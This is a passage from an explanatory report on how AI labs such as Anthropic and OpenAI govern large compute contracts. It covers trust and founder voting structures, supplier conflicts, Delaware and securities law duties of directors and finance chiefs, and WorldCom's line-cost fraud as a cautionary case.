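One of Anthropic's two centers of control is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an attempt to "fine-tune" corporate governance for the challenges of very powerful AI. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors.

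The other is a company owned by seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Its single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Investors who buy ordinary shares split the other 49.9 percent, so they can't win a general vote if the founders oppose them.

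The seven founders vote their special share by majority, so any four can decide how to use it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among ordinary shares. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

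The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder held about 240 million shares. A block of 846.8 million shares was about 5 percent of the company, so the seven founders together owned roughly 10 percent. Each could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say over the special share. If all seven did so, they would control most of the general vote with about 0.2 percent of the stock.

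Anthropic's board would decide on a compute contract, and the trust's four directors could block it if they voted together. The trustees themselves could not block it. Anthropic told investors that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence spending by choosing directors and giving advice.

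The majority of four is also less secure than it looks. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own. One of the four was also empty in early October 2026. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, identified the other three trust directors as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell is a former finance chief of both Microsoft and General Motors, so he has experience with large capital budgets.

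An empty seat matters because it can leave the board tied. Under the charter in force that October, the chief executive had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three sitting trust directors had opposed a compute contract and the other three directors had supported it, Dario Amodei could have approved it himself. Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, which may have changed the rule. If the rule still applies, the trust can prevent such a tie by keeping all four of its seats filled, as loops urged it to do.

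The trust directors could also, in principle, dismiss Amodei. A tie would presumably not be enough, and his own vote would not decide the matter, since he would have a conflict of interest. Either all four trust directors would need to agree, or three would need the support of a director whom the founders helped elect.

Getting good information may be harder. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), Daniela Amodei is both the company's president and the chair of its board. A chair usually shapes the board's agenda, so she and her brother Dario, the chief executive, have a lot of influence over what the other directors discuss. The trust had a right to advance notice of some events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. A compute contract, however large, is a different kind of event, so the trustees would probably hear about one from the directors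 they elected or from management.

Anthropic has one firm safeguard, the independent audit committee that Nasdaq requires. The committee gives Krishna Rao, the finance chief, a way to raise doubts about compute spending without the Amodeis in the room. Anthropic is a controlled company, meaning that one holder has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq excuses such companies from having a majority of independent directors, but they still need the audit committee.

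### Overriding the trust, and enforcing it

Until the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, as Fortune reported in June 2026. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as giving the founders a similar power if the employees agree. For that purpose, employees other than the co-founders receive special shares that carry votes only on certain matters and have no economic value. An employee who leaves for a competitor loses these shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

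If Mowshowitz is right, the listing moved the power to override the trust from investors to people who work at the company. That probably protects the trust better in a dispute over safety, since many employees joined because of the mission. It protects the trust less well in a dispute over compute, because founders who want to grow and employees who want chips for their research would oppose an attempt to slow the company's purchases, and both groups hold a great deal of stock.

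The trust's outside lawyers described their design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A 2024 critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, quotes them as writing that Anthropic itself could enforce the trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a sufficient percentage of the company. Neither has much reason to sue trustees for being too relaxed about growth. The critique's larger complaint was that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. The trust has since gained its board majority, which answers part of the complaint, but it has yet to oppose the founders publicly.

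The trustees' independence depends a good deal on who they are. The founders helped pick the first trustees, and existing trustees choose new ones. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nobody has suggested that he was lenient with the company beforehand, but a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with management. Requiring trustees to wait a few years before joining the company would remove that reason.

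The four people serving in November were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a physicist; and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may help with compute spending, since Bernanke in particular knows what happens to institutions that can't meet their obligations in a bad year.

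### Founder control elsewhere

| Company | Who controls the votes | Who could replace the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation appoints and removes all directors | The commercial board, or the Foundation by changing that board |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' share has 50.1 percent of the general vote | The board, if the trust's directors stay united |
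| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61 percent of the votes | The board in law, but Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with a majority through shares that carry extra votes | The board in law, but Musk can replace the directors |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes between them | The board, with the founders' support |

Directors at Meta and SpaceX can question and advise Zuckerberg and Musk, who may take their advice. But if a board refused a contract its founder really wanted, he could elect directors who would approve it. A finance chief at either company who appeals to the board is therefore appealing to people the founder can replace.

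Alphabet's share structure resembles Meta's, but its founders, Page and Brin, no longer run the company. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, holds few of the votes, so he has to keep their confidence. If he and Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief, disagreed about how much to build, Page and Brin could settle it. They might not favor caution, though, since Brin in particular has taken a close interest in Alphabet's AI work.

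### Suppliers that also own shares and lend money

According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4 percent. Both also sell computing to Anthropic. Shareholders usually want a company to avoid waste, but those that also sell to it may not mind some kinds.

Suppose Anthropic pays Amazon $1 billion for capacity that it never uses. If Anthropic's value falls by the same amount, Amazon's stake loses about $146 million. But Amazon has also collected the $1 billion, so it comes out ahead unless providing the idle capacity cost it more than $854 million, while every other shareholder loses. This calculation is rough, and Amazon would lose much more if Anthropic failed, so it is in Amazon's interest for Anthropic to buy capacity generously but stay in business.

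Amazon also records accounting gains as Anthropic's valuation rises. These came to $16.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*.

These two suppliers have little direct power over the board because both hold a class of stock without votes on general matters. So do the seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately alongside the public offering: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. None of these companies elects Anthropic's directors, so the board should have no trouble finding people without ties to a supplier to approve a contract with one. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contracts give them rights their shares do not, but there is no sign that any supplier has used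 those rights to pressure Anthropic.

The contracts deserve directors' attention because they can make a large order look cheaper than it is. Under Broadcom's financing, Anthropic can pay its chip rent with notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, rising to 13 percent during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period," and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with notes and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and about $1.90 billion at the higher rate. A presentation that shows only the cash Anthropic must pay in the next two years would leave out most of this cost.

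Funding tied to milestones can also influence how much computing a lab buys. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. A finance chief who proposed taking fewer chips, or taking them later, would also have had to explain the lost funding. AMD paid $2.5 billion of this at the listing without waiting for the milestones, so less of the funding depended on taking the chips.

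Investors also have reason to be careful about treating these purchases as a sign of confidence, because only about $13.5 billion of the $26 billion was new. Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion counted toward money they had already promised.

OpenAI also has financial ties to its suppliers. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27 percent of the company, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That same month, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as it deployed AMD's chips. In judging the chip order, OpenAI's directors could reasonably count the stock as a discount, but its value depended on AMD's share price, which was likely to be low if demand for AI chips fell.

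### Deals with an executive's other companies

Conflicts of interest are more serious when an executive personally owns part of the supplier. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman was an early investor. It has also discussed buying electricity from Helion, a fusion-power start-up where Altman chaired the board and had invested $375 million of his own money. He reportedly stayed out of the talks, and he stepped down as chairman in March 2026 as they advanced.

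The size of the Cerebras contract does not show that Altman influenced it, since OpenAI badly needed compute and Cerebras makes chips that process users' requests unusually fast. But Altman received no OpenAI shares in the 2025 reorganization, so on paper he had more to gain from Cerebras winning the order than from OpenAI getting a good price. Directors need to keep him out of the decision and compare the price with what other suppliers would charge, rather than trust his intentions.

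OpenAI's board tightened its policy on conflicts of interest after the 2024 review, and the company has said that independent directors handle such conflicts. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish which directors voted on the deals, what they knew about Altman's stake or whether they sought other bids. When it files to sell shares to the public, it will have to describe large transactions with its own executives and how it approves them. The finance chief would normally prepare the price comparison, but if she reports to the executive with the stake, it would be better for the independent directors to request the comparison themselves.

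Musk's companies often do business with one another. xAI bought batteries from Tesla for its data centers, and SpaceX invested in xAI before acquiring it. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders held a non-binding vote on whether Tesla should invest in xAI too. More voted for it than against, but many abstained. In January 2026, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion.

Tesla at least asked its shareholders, and Musk owned far less than half of the company. He controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so their directors could negotiate a price but had little prospect of stopping a deal he wanted. The danger is that companies controlled by one person can keep paying for each other's data centers after outside investors would have stopped.

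### Does freedom from shareholders lead to better decisions?

The case for these structures is that AI takes years of investment, and that public shareholders might force a company to cut research or rush products to improve the next quarter's results. Shareholders can be fickle about compute. In January 2026 they punished Microsoft for building capacity it badly needed. A founder who can ignore such a reaction has an advantage.

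Share prices also offer some evidence. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock, usually to keep founders in control, beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

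The gap is large, but founder control may not have caused it. Founders can demand extra votes more easily when many investors want to own their company, so the better companies would have ended up with more than one class of stock even if the votes made no difference. Three years is also a short period for judging contracts that run into the 2030s.

Critics say the structures leave public shareholders little say over a company's direction, as Kahn reports of Anthropic. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) and argues that all three end up resolving tensions in favor of financial interest, whatever their legal form. She may be right about the mission, but financial interest does little to settle how much to spend on compute, since Altman and Friar could both have claimed to be following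 it.

The argument for protecting founders from shareholders seems weaker for compute than for safety. Anthropic may need that protection to hold back a profitable model, but it much less clearly needs it to sign a data center lease, a commercial bet that investors are reasonably well placed to judge. Anthropic's governance partly allows for this, because the trust's directors can stop a contract even when the founders want it, while nobody at Meta or SpaceX has that power.

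Shareholders without votes can still refuse to put in more money. OpenAI's investors appoint none of its directors, but they were reportedly slow to fund it late in 2026. By the time investors refuse, however, the company has usually signed the contracts it wanted the money for.

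## What does the law require of directors and finance chiefs?

Directors who approve a compute contract that later bankrupts their company are usually not personally liable, because judges look at how the directors reached the decision and rarely at whether it was a good one. Finance chiefs face more legal risk, especially once the company sells shares to the public, because they then sign statements about its finances and can be personally liable if those statements mislead investors.

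OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but both are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines the duties their directors and officers owe them. Judges of the state's Court of Chancery, who hear business disputes without a jury, have developed many of the rules case by case.

### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision would help the company. Chandler (2009), in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, explains that a judge will not second-guess directors who had no conflict of interest, followed a rational process and considered the important information reasonably available to them. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder has to show a conflict, bad faith or gross negligence, which in Delaware means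 conduct close to recklessness.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale. They had approved it in about two hours, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the agreement. A board that approved a $100 billion compute contract in the same way would risk a similar finding.

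Directors who were careless might still not have to pay damages. The year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to the state's corporation law. It lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies have such a clause. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. If the finance chief tells the board that the company can afford a contract, the directors can generally rely on that unless they have reason to doubt it.

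### The duty of oversight

Directors can also do harm by paying no attention, and the business judgment rule does not protect a board that never made a decision. The duty of oversight covers such inattention. Chancellor William Allen set it out in *In re Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health care company whose employees had allegedly broken a federal law against paying for patient referrals. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure important information reaches them, but that "only a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would make them liable.

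The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. In both cases the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

The complaint in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) met the test. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A shareholder alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, that it had no procedure for regular reports on food safety, and that its minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. The directors replied that managers had kept them informed about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme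 Court thought that was not enough and let the suit go ahead, without deciding whether the directors were liable.

Until 2023, Delaware judges applied the duty of oversight only to directors. Laster (2023), a judge of the Court of Chancery, extended it to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster reasoned that officers are at work every day while a board meets perhaps six to ten times a year, so directors can supervise the company only if officers keep them informed.

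An officer's duty usually covers only that officer's own area, and Laster used the finance chief as an example. A finance chief must try in good faith to set up systems that show the company's financial position, and must deal with warning signs or report them to more senior officers or the board. A finance chief who concludes that the lab can't pay its future compute bills must therefore tell a more senior officer or the board. Telling the chief executive will often be enough, but it would be a weak defense if the chief executive was keeping the figures from the board.

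The McDonald's shareholders eventually lost. In a second opinion that March, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings, even if their response may not have fixed the problem. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* ended the case against Fairhurst because the shareholders had neither asked the board to sue him nor shown that asking would be pointless. A claim for harm to the company belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it.

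That obstacle disappears in a bankruptcy, because a trustee takes over the company's claims and, as Laster points out, has no past ties to the officers. Since August 2022 a charter can excuse officers as well as directors from paying for carelessness, but officers are protected only in suits that shareholders bring for themselves, not against the company's own claims. An oversight claim against a finance chief would still require bad faith. But Laster also cites a 2010 decision under which gross negligence was enough to make an officer liable for failing to pass on information. If a lab collapsed, its finance chief could have to pay for leaving the board uninformed through gross negligence, while directors who had asked too few questions paid nothing.

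### Why Citigroup's directors did not have to pay

A compute contract that goes wrong usually only loses the company money, whereas food safety failures and harassment break the law. The nearest precedent is the *Citigroup* case, which William Chandler, then head of the Court of Chancery, decided in February 2009.

Shareholders wanted Citigroup's directors and officers to repay the bank's losses on about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Citigroup had promised some investors that it would buy back their mortgage investments at the original price, which cost it little until the market fell. In January 2008 the bank announced an $18.1 billion write-down and a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion.

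The shareholders listed warnings going back to 2005, when the economist Paul Krugman wrote about signs of a housing bubble. Mortgage lenders had since gone bankrupt, rating agencies had downgraded mortgage bonds, and other banks had reported billions in losses. The shareholders added that most of the directors sat on the audit and risk committee and counted as financial experts.

Chandler dismissed all of these claims before trial. Citigroup's risk committee had met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007, and the shareholders accepted that the bank had procedures for monitoring risk. The warnings described a worsening market but did not point to wrongdoing inside the bank. Chandler wrote that, at most, they suggested the directors had made bad business decisions. He did not hold directors who were experts to a higher standard.

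His main reason was that a judge who knows how a bet turned out can't reliably tell bad judgment from bad luck. Directors might correctly estimate that a huge loss is very unlikely, and the company might suffer it anyway. If directors had to pay whenever that happened, they would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take. In a footnote he asked why directors who must pay for failing to foresee a crash should not also pay for failing to profit from it. Buyers of computing make both kinds of mistake, so a judge who made one lab's directors pay for ordering too much would have to explain why Microsoft's directors owed nothing for the capacity the company gave up.

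This reasoning is persuasive about how much risk directors may take, but less persuasive about what information they need before taking it. A judge can check whether directors saw an estimate of losses in a bad year without deciding whether they should have accepted the risk. Allen had also written in *Caremark* that directors need information about "business performance" as well as legal compliance. Chandler accepted that a shareholder might succeed with such a claim on other facts. The law firm that represented Citigroup later called the decision both the birth announcement and the obituary of a duty to oversee business performance. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009) concludes that the duty may exist but is extraordinarily hard to enforce.

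Chandler let only one claim proceed, in which the shareholders argued that the board wasted company money on the pay package it gave Charles Prince, the departing chief executive.

### If a compute contract ruins a lab

Suppose a lab signs a take-or-pay contract for $100 billion, revenue stalls, and the lab fails. If the directors had seen the low end of the forecast, asked about the exit terms and owned no part of the supplier, they would almost certainly be safe from liability, even if the finance chief had argued against the contract. In his second McDonald's opinion, Laster wrote that directors who learn the company is heading for harm must respond, but that the choice of response is itself a business judgment. Directors can therefore consider the finance chief's objection and sign anyway. A record of the objection may even help them, since it shows that they knew about the danger when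 they decided.

Other facts would change the result.

| What happened | The directors | The officers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the board what a bad year would cost, and it didn't ask | Possibly grossly negligent, but a charter clause usually spares them from paying | The company or a bankruptcy trustee could sue for gross negligence |
| The company had no way of reporting its compute bills to the board | Possible breach of oversight, if they knew they were neglecting their duty | The finance chief is exposed too, because this is the finance chief's area |
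| The chief executive owned part of the supplier | A judge may ask whether the price was fair, unless independent directors properly approved the deal | The chief executive may have to repay the company |
| Somebody hid the finance chief's warning | Safe if they relied on the papers in good faith | Whoever hid it to get the deal approved probably acted disloyally |

A claim over a hidden warning is probably the most dangerous of these for a chief executive, because no charter clause can excuse disloyalty. But such a claim is hard to prove, and Delaware made it harder in 2025.

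### The 2025 changes to Delaware law

Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, narrowed the records that shareholders can demand under section 220 before they sue. They can usually get board minutes and the papers directors received, but not emails between executives. If a finance chief objected only by email or in conversation, shareholders might never find out. A finance chief who thinks a contract is dangerous should therefore ask for the objection to be included in the board papers, where it also helps show that they did their job.

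The same bill rewrote section 144, which covers deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest. If the board knows about an executive's interest, and most of the disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, a shareholder can no longer win damages or have the deal undone because of the conflict. If most of the board has a conflict, the approval must come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors. OpenAI's purchase from Cerebras, in which Altman had invested, would be protected from such challenges if OpenAI's directors followed these steps.

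Most deals with a controlling shareholder now need only the approval of an independent committee or a vote of the other shareholders to get the protection of the business judgment rule. Previously, they often needed both. The bill also says that a shareholder with less than a third of the votes does not count as controlling, which keeps Amazon and Google outside these rules when they sell computing to Anthropic. Supporters wanted to stop companies from moving to other states, as Tesla and SpaceX had moved to Texas. Critics objected that the bill took protection away from ordinary shareholders. Judges are now less likely to question the price of a compute contract, so much depends on how hard the independent directors question it before they approve the deal.

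### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires their directors to weigh profit against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Lévesque notes that Anthropic's charter commits it to building advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

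This gives directors more freedom both to refuse compute contracts and to sign them. They could turn down a profitable contract because a bankrupt lab can't pursue its mission, or sign a very large one because the mission requires a leading model. Under section 365, an informed director without a conflict of interest satisfies the balancing duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve the decision. Almost any compute contract that a board had seriously discussed would meet this standard.

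Few people can sue over how directors strike this balance. Customers, neighbors of a data center and the general public cannot, even though directors must consider the people the company affects. Section 367 limits such suits to shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. When Anthropic listed at $83 a share, the threshold fell from about $28 billion of stock to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares. At OpenAI, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation each own enough to sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also act, but through their authority over the Foundation as a charity and the conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025.

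### What changes when a lab sells shares to the public

Section 6 of the Securities Act of 1933 requires the finance chief to sign the registration statement. Section 11 makes everyone who signed it, and every director, liable to investors if it contained a material misstatement or left out something needed to keep it from being misleading. Investors don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defense, but individuals can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was accurate.

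That defense is hardest for the finance chief to establish, since he or she knows the numbers best. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in 1961 and went bankrupt the next year after too many alleys had opened. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal judge rejected the defense of its finance chief, who had known about the problems that the registration statement left out.

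Investors bought about 1.127 billion Anthropic shares at $83. If the shares lost half their value because of a misstatement, the damages could in theory reach almost $47 billion. The company and its insurers normally pay most of any settlement, but a finance chief can't rely on this if the company is running out of money.

Forecasts are a particular problem for a lab that needs future growth to pay its bills. A 1995 federal law protects many of a listed company's forecasts if the company warns investors about what could go wrong, but not in an initial public offering. A lab going public can leave revenue forecasts out of its filing, but it must still discuss whether it can pay its known obligations. Companies usually write that they believe their cash will last at least a year. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), a sincere belief that turns out wrong does not by itself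 make the company liable. But the company can be liable if its managers did not really believe the statement, or left out facts that undercut it. If the finance chief had written a private memo doubting that revenue would cover the compute bills, it would be very useful evidence for investors suing the company.

The rules on disclosure are much stricter. Citigroup's finance chief, Gary Crittenden, was among the defendants in the case that Chandler dismissed. But in 2010 the US securities regulator accused Citigroup of telling investors that it had $13 billion or less of subprime exposure when it had more than $50 billion. Citigroup paid $75 million and Crittenden paid $100,000, without admitting or denying the charges.

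After the listing, the chief executive and the finance chief must certify every quarterly and annual report under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They state that, to their knowledge, the report is not misleading, and that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's controls. Under section 906, an executive who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. If misconduct by anyone at the company forces it to correct its accounts, section 304 can require both executives to repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares, even if they did nothing wrong.

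An audit committee also becomes compulsory, even at a controlled company such as Anthropic. Federal and Nasdaq rules require all its members to be independent, although a newly listed company has up to a year to comply. The committee hires the auditor, can pay for its own advisers and must let employees raise accounting concerns anonymously.

These requirements give a finance chief good reasons to resist an early listing. The company's systems must track contracts whose payments depend on delivery dates and suppliers' financing, and the finance chief may want another year to test those systems. Waiting also shows whether revenue is growing fast enough to sign the statements about cash safely. Friar's reported doubts about listing OpenAI in 2026 would be consistent with these concerns, though no public evidence shows that liability was her reason. But a finance chief might instead want to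 list sooner, because selling shares raises money for compute.

Going public also gives the finance chief some power. A chief executive can sign a compute contract over the finance chief's objection, but the company can't file a registration statement without the finance chief's signature. Replacing a finance chief who refused to sign would delay the share sale and alarm the banks. Once the company is public, it must announce a finance chief's departure within four business days, though it doesn't have to give a reason.

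### Who protects a finance chief who speaks up?

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars a listed company from punishing employees, including executives, for reporting what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or a breach of the securities rules. They can report it to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. As worded, the section covers companies that have registered shares or already have to file public reports. It therefore appears to leave out a lab that is still preparing its first public sale of shares, when its executives are deciding what to tell investors.

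The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies because they can also defraud the investors who buy their shares. It offers double back pay to employees who suffer retaliation, and people whose tips lead to large penalties can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the securities regulator. A finance chief at a private lab who warns the board first, as most companies would want, has no protection under that law if the chief executive retaliates before the finance chief reports to the regulator. California's labor code partly fills this gap by protecting employees who report a suspected violation of the law to someone with authority over them.

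None of these laws protects an executive who says a contract is too big. Buying too much compute is legal, so a chief executive can generally dismiss a finance chief for opposing it. The finance chief would have a much stronger claim if dismissed for warning that the company was telling investors it could pay its bills when its own forecast showed it could not.

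## What happened to organizations that bought capacity for demand that did not come?

WorldCom, an American telephone and internet company, signed multi-year leases on network lines because its managers expected internet traffic to multiply. When traffic fell short, its finance chief falsified the accounts to hide the cost, and the company went bankrupt in 2002. Two decades earlier, a builder of nuclear plants defaulted on about $2.25 billion of bonds after abandoning two of them. In the contracts for those plants, 88 electric utilities in the American West had agreed to pay even if the plants were never finished, but a court released them.

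Both cases resemble that of a lab that signs a take-or-pay contract based on a forecast, but the differences affect how much a lab can learn from these cases.

### WorldCom's empty lines

Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, built the company by buying others, largely with its own shares. At its peak in the summer of 1999, the stock market valued it at more than $180 billion, according to the fraud complaint that the SEC, the US securities regulator, later filed against the finance chief, Scott Sullivan. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) gives the fullest account of what followed. All three were new directors when they investigated the fraud, and they could not interview Ebbers or Sullivan.

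WorldCom employees said that senior managers showed little interest in costs before 2000. The network engineers feared running short of capacity for customers the sales staff might bring in, so the company signed long fixed-rate leases and joined a group building an expensive ocean cable. Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's finance chief, later wrote that management had expected demand to keep growing eightfold a year.

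Forecasts like that go wrong quickly. A company that leases enough capacity for traffic to grow eightfold each year for two years has 64 times its starting capacity. If traffic only doubles each year, the company uses a sixteenth of that capacity.

By mid-2000 WorldCom was leasing lines that carried far less traffic than it had planned, and it kept paying for them because the penalties for ending the leases early were so heavy. New and failing competitors were slashing their prices, which forced WorldCom to cut its own. About half of its total expenses were "line costs," the price of carrying calls and data, much of which it owed to other network owners.

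### How Sullivan hid the cost

WorldCom told investors that line costs were holding steady at about 42 percent of revenue, when they were often above 50 percent. In 1999 and 2000 its accountants closed much of the gap by drawing down reserves, which are amounts set aside in the accounts for expected bills. In its complaint against David Myers, the controller who ran accounting under Sullivan, the SEC alleged that the accountants stopped when the reserves were so low that management feared discovery.

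In July 2000, an accounting manager had already suggested treating the unused capacity as an asset. Myers and a colleague rejected the idea because they could find no support for it in the accounting rules. But on April 17, 2001, network managers reported that they could not cut costs enough to reach Sullivan's target. Nine days later, WorldCom announced a ratio of 42 percent, after moving $544 million of line costs into its asset accounts.

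A company normally deducts running costs, such as rent, from its revenue straight away. If it buys something that will last, such as a cable, it records the purchase as an asset and deducts the cost gradually over the asset's life. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million, pays $50 million for leased lines and spends $53 million on everything else. Its finance chief then records $8 million of the line rent as an asset.

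| $ million | Correct accounts | After moving $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Line costs | 50 | 42 |
| Other costs | 53 | 53 |
| Profit | −3 | 5 |
| New assets | 0 | 8 |
| Change in cash | −3 | −3 |

The company now reports a profit instead of a loss, and its reported line costs have fallen to 42 percent of revenue, but it has still paid out $3 million more than it received. It must also deduct the $8 million eventually, which adds $0.8 million a year to its costs over ten years. If business stays the same and the finance chief stops the entries, the company will report a loss of $3.8 million the next year. Myers told the internal auditors that once the entries had started, it was difficult to stop.

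WorldCom made $3.5 billion of such entries over five consecutive quarters. In the last, the first quarter of 2002, it reported a pre-tax profit of $240 million instead of a loss of $578 million.

When the board asked Sullivan to justify the entries, he argued that WorldCom should defer the cost of spare capacity until the capacity earned revenue. Idle leases explain little more than a third of the 2001 entries, which totaled about $2.7 billion. Early that year, the network managers had listed about $971 million of full-year costs that the company might defer. Overbuying put WorldCom under pressure, but so did falling prices and Ebbers's promises of double-digit growth.

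A lab that records leased chips as assets isn't necessarily doing what Sullivan did. US accounting rules now require companies to record most leases of more than a year on the balance sheet, along with the debt they create. The lab still has to deduct the cost over the time it has the equipment, whereas Sullivan postponed recording costs that belonged to periods already over.

### An auditor who went around the finance chief

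Employees in several accounting groups knew about the entries, and some refused to make them. They did not go to the internal auditors because they understood that internal audit reported to Sullivan, as it did in most respects.

The auditors nearly found the fraud themselves in late 2001. A chart they received showed $2.3 billion of capital spending under the heading "Corporate," about a third of the company's total for the first nine months of the year. One of them asked what kinds of projects this covered. Their final report listed only $174 million under that heading, with a footnote that the figure excluded line costs.

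In May 2002, a month after Ebbers resigned, Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, moved up the date of a second audit of capital spending. Sullivan asked her to delay it, but she continued. Her colleague Gene Morse found the entries soon after he got access to the accounting system. They were easy to spot because they were very large, round sums. On June 17 Myers admitted to Cooper that he had nothing to support them.

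Cooper had already gone to Max Bobbitt, the director who chaired the audit committee, and to the company's new outside auditor, KPMG. Sullivan asked Bobbitt to hold off telling the rest of the committee, and Bobbitt refused. The board fired Sullivan, and WorldCom disclosed the fraud on June 25. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. According to the SEC, shareholders lost everything and bondholders about two-thirds of their money. Beresford and colleagues eventually counted more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries.

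Having a finance chief was no safeguard here, even though Sullivan saw the danger. In June 2001 he left Ebbers a voicemail complaining that one-time items were disguising the state of the business and warning, "We are going to dig ourselves into a huge hole." He kept directing false entries for another year. Beresford and colleagues found no direct evidence that Ebbers knew about the line-cost entries, though Sullivan told Bobbitt that he did. Sullivan later pleaded guilty and testified against Ebbers, and a jury convicted Ebbers of fraud in 2005.

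A lab that gives its finance chief more power over compute should therefore make sure its internal auditors don't depend on that person. Cooper succeeded because she could reach a director who was willing to act.

### What WorldCom's directors did not ask
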